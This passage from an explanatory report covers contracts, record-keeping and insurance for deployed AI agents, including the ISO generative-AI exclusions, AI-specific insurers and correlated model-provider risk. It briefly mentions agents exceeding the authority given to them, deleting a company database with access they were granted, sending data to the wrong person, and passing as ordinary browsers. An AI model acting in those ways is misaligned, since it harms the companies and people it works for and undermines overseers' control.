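A customer can also buy a finished service instead of access to software. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* suggests this model because customers want an agent to complete a process correctly. Contracts have begun to move towards it. PYMNTS's *Contracting for Agentic AI Is Starting to Look Like Outsourcing* reports that some now specify permissions, monitoring duties and a right to terminate if risk passes a threshold. Clifford Chance expects standard terms to improve too, but for now mainly customers who pay large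 sums can negotiate.

Smaller customers will probably do better to ask for records than for a higher liability cap. A right to export logs, a longer retention period after termination and notice of model changes would cost a provider little and not expose it to unlimited liability. Providers may still resist, partly because good records help customers to sue. *For Your AIs Only* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) found that vendors were unwilling to agree to transparency clauses because they wanted to protect their "crown jewels", so customers were concentrating on comprehensive records that they could examine if something went wrong.

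### When a monitoring gap breaks a contract

Suppose a payroll company promises its business clients to log all access to their data, have a person review every payment, and report any security incident within 48 hours. It then lets an agent make payments through an account that staff also use. The company breaks its promise of review the first time nobody checks a payment, even if every payment is correct. It may also break its promise of logging, depending on the wording, because the log records access but not whether it was by the agent or an employee. A client that discovers this in an audit may be able to demand changes or end the contract, but it will recover little money if it has lost nothing.

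The third promise depends on when the 48 hours start. If they start at the incident, the company can miss the deadline before it knows anything has happened. If they start at discovery, a company that has not detected the incident is not late, although the client may argue that proper monitoring would have revealed it sooner.

The payroll company may also have promised its clients more than its provider promised it. If it is liable to a client for up to $1 million and can recover only $100,000 from the provider, it could bear up to $900,000 itself.

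Deadlines apply to claims against the provider as well. Under OpenAI's older terms, a customer seeking an indemnity must give prompt written notice of the claim and cooperate, which includes preserving and sharing the relevant content. A customer that has deleted the content may therefore weaken its claim to its only indemnity. xAI requires customers to report unauthorised use of its services promptly, so they need to be able to detect it.

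Missing records also help the provider defend itself. Bristows notes that contracts typically require customers to have a person check the agent's outputs and actions. If the payroll company sues over a wrong payment, the provider can argue that someone at the company should have caught the error. Without a record of the approval, the company cannot show that an employee checked the payment, as the contract required, or that the error was hard to see.

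A deployer may also be bound by terms it never negotiated. According to PromptArmor, JPMorgan Chase requires AI agents that use its services to identify themselves and label their traffic. The bank also holds the customer responsible for an agent's errors, even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". A company could unknowingly breach these terms if its agent looks like an ordinary person's browser, as some products in the AI Agent Index do.

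### What ordinary insurance still covers

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. If a policy doesn't exclude AI, the insurer may have to pay for a loss that AI caused, which insurers call "silent" cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this to the period about twenty years ago when insurers were paying for hacking losses under general policies, although they had never priced that risk. They responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies.

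In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each one removes from general liability cover.

| Form | Losses arising out of generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
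| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the forms' definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-learning system trained on data that can produce content such as text, images or code. Any agent built on a language model would meet this definition.

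It is not known how many insurers use the forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, had seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use them, but expected some to hold back because broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells cover for generative AI and so stands to gain from the exclusions, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the forms immediately.

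The ISO forms matter less for many office agents than the headlines suggest, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury to other people and damage to their property. It would not usually have paid for the company's own deleted database. The misdirected email is a less clear case, because disclosing someone's details might count as an invasion of privacy.

In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced a broader exclusion for policies covering directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as well as claims about the policyholder's own AI policies and procedures. The insurance might therefore not cover a board accused of failing to oversee the company's agents.

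Cyber insurers are generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The insurer QBE still covers conventional cyber incidents that begin with an AI-related event. Coverage is harder to determine when there is no attacker. Most cyber policies are written for security events, such as break-ins, but an agent can delete a database using access the company deliberately gave it. If an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may not classify that as a cyber event.

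Cyber or property insurance might also cover business lost when an AI system fails, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). But companies can easily overestimate their cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, told Hinton (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026) that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies have not bought AI-specific cover.

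An agent's log may determine which policy covers a loss. This could happen if someone's private details reach a stranger and the company has both a general liability policy with an AI exclusion and a separate policy for its agents. In American law, the policyholder generally has to prove that a loss falls within the policy, while the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies.

| What the records show | General policy with AI exclusion | Policy for AI agents |
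|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the email | Excluded | Covered, if the other conditions are met |
| An employee sent it | Covered, if the policy covers such disclosures | Not covered |
| Nothing, because both used one account | The insurer may fail to prove the exclusion | The company may fail to prove its claim |

Without a record, both insurers can dispute the claim, and the company may have to pay lawyers to argue with each. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, by insuranceintel, also cites missing logs, prompts and version histories as a reason insurers find AI claims hard to investigate.

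### Policies written for agents

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists several policies that cover AI explicitly.

| Policy | Start | Limit or intended customer |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla, with the insurers Chaucer and Axis | April 2025 | $25 million since January 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | July 2025 | $50 million, tied to an audit |
| Testudo, with backing from the Lloyd's market | January 2026 | Mid-sized companies |
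| HSB, part of Munich Re | March 2026 | Small businesses |

AIUC ties insurance to monitoring most clearly. Its standard, AIUC-1, has six principles, according to arc42's *AIUC-1*. One of them, accountability, calls for clear audit trails, logging and human oversight of all agent actions. Certification ends with an independent audit of the evidence, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often enforce the steps a company must take to get certified.

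A company that already keeps good records for an auditor could also use them to get insurance. Accredited outside auditors collect the evidence, but AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It earns more if more agents pass, although it also has a reason to be strict if it bears enough of the losses on agents it has certified.

Insurers disagree on whether they need this much information. Testudo's policy covers unauthorised disclosure of data and financial loss to others from AI errors, and Independent Agent reports that it requires no invasive audits. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk.

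The argument for closer monitoring is that it helps insurers set prices. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 1% annual chance of a $1.2 million loss, and the other half have a 6% chance. The expected losses are $12,000 and $72,000 a year. An insurer that cannot tell the two groups apart has to charge everyone at least the average, $42,000. Careful companies may then decide not to buy, which leaves the insurer with the riskier ones and forces the price up again. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article in an actuaries' magazine, considers thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour enough on their own to make agents hard to price. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from agents' observed behaviour, the setting they work in and what their customers stand to lose.

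Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that agents change too quickly for past claims to predict future ones, so insurers should also test agents before covering them. They recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A deployer without usable traces would then have trouble getting claims paid as well as getting cover. Several of the paper's contributors work for AIUC, QBE and the insurance broker Aon, which all stand to gain from a larger market for agent insurance.

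One deployer's monitoring cannot solve the problem of failures that affect many deployers at once. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. If 1,000 policyholders each have an independent 3% annual chance of a $1.2 million loss, an insurer can expect about 30 claims a year, totalling $36 million, and will seldom see many more. If they all depend on one model that has a 3% annual chance of failing everywhere at once, the average annual loss is the same, but a year in which the model fails costs $1.2 billion. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. If a provider then replaced a model with a faulty one, a deployer's contract could cap its claim against the provider and its insurance could exclude the loss.

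### What the terms reveal about risk

Providers' liability caps are weak evidence of how often they expect agents to fail, because conventional software has had similar caps for decades. The newer clauses about agents' actions are more informative. OpenAI, Docker and Splunk each decided that the old wording was not enough, which suggests that their lawyers take claims over agents' actions seriously, but does not show that many customers have made such claims.

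AI exclusions in insurance policies are not a reliable measure of losses, because insurers exclude both risks they consider high and risks they can't price. Lyons and Claims Journal both stress how little claims history there is. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That rise doesn't measure mistakes by agents, because most AI litigation has concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors.

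Insurers may also be overestimating how well their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. They contrast this with another survey, in which one in five businesses reported mature governance of agents. The two surveys had different respondents and different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive. But if the underwriters are too optimistic, they are charging too little for the risk.

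Offers of insurance are even weaker evidence. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), based on an interview with Kvist, reports that AIUC issued its first policy for an agent in February 2026, covering data leaks and financial loss from an agent's false statements. The announcement shows that insurers were willing to accept this risk from one company on terms they chose, but not that they have paid a claim. A $50 million limit is only the most a policy could pay, and the amount a customer receives depends on deductibles, exclusions and conditions. If a policy requires the company to log every action its agents take, the insurer may refuse to pay for a failure that the log missed.
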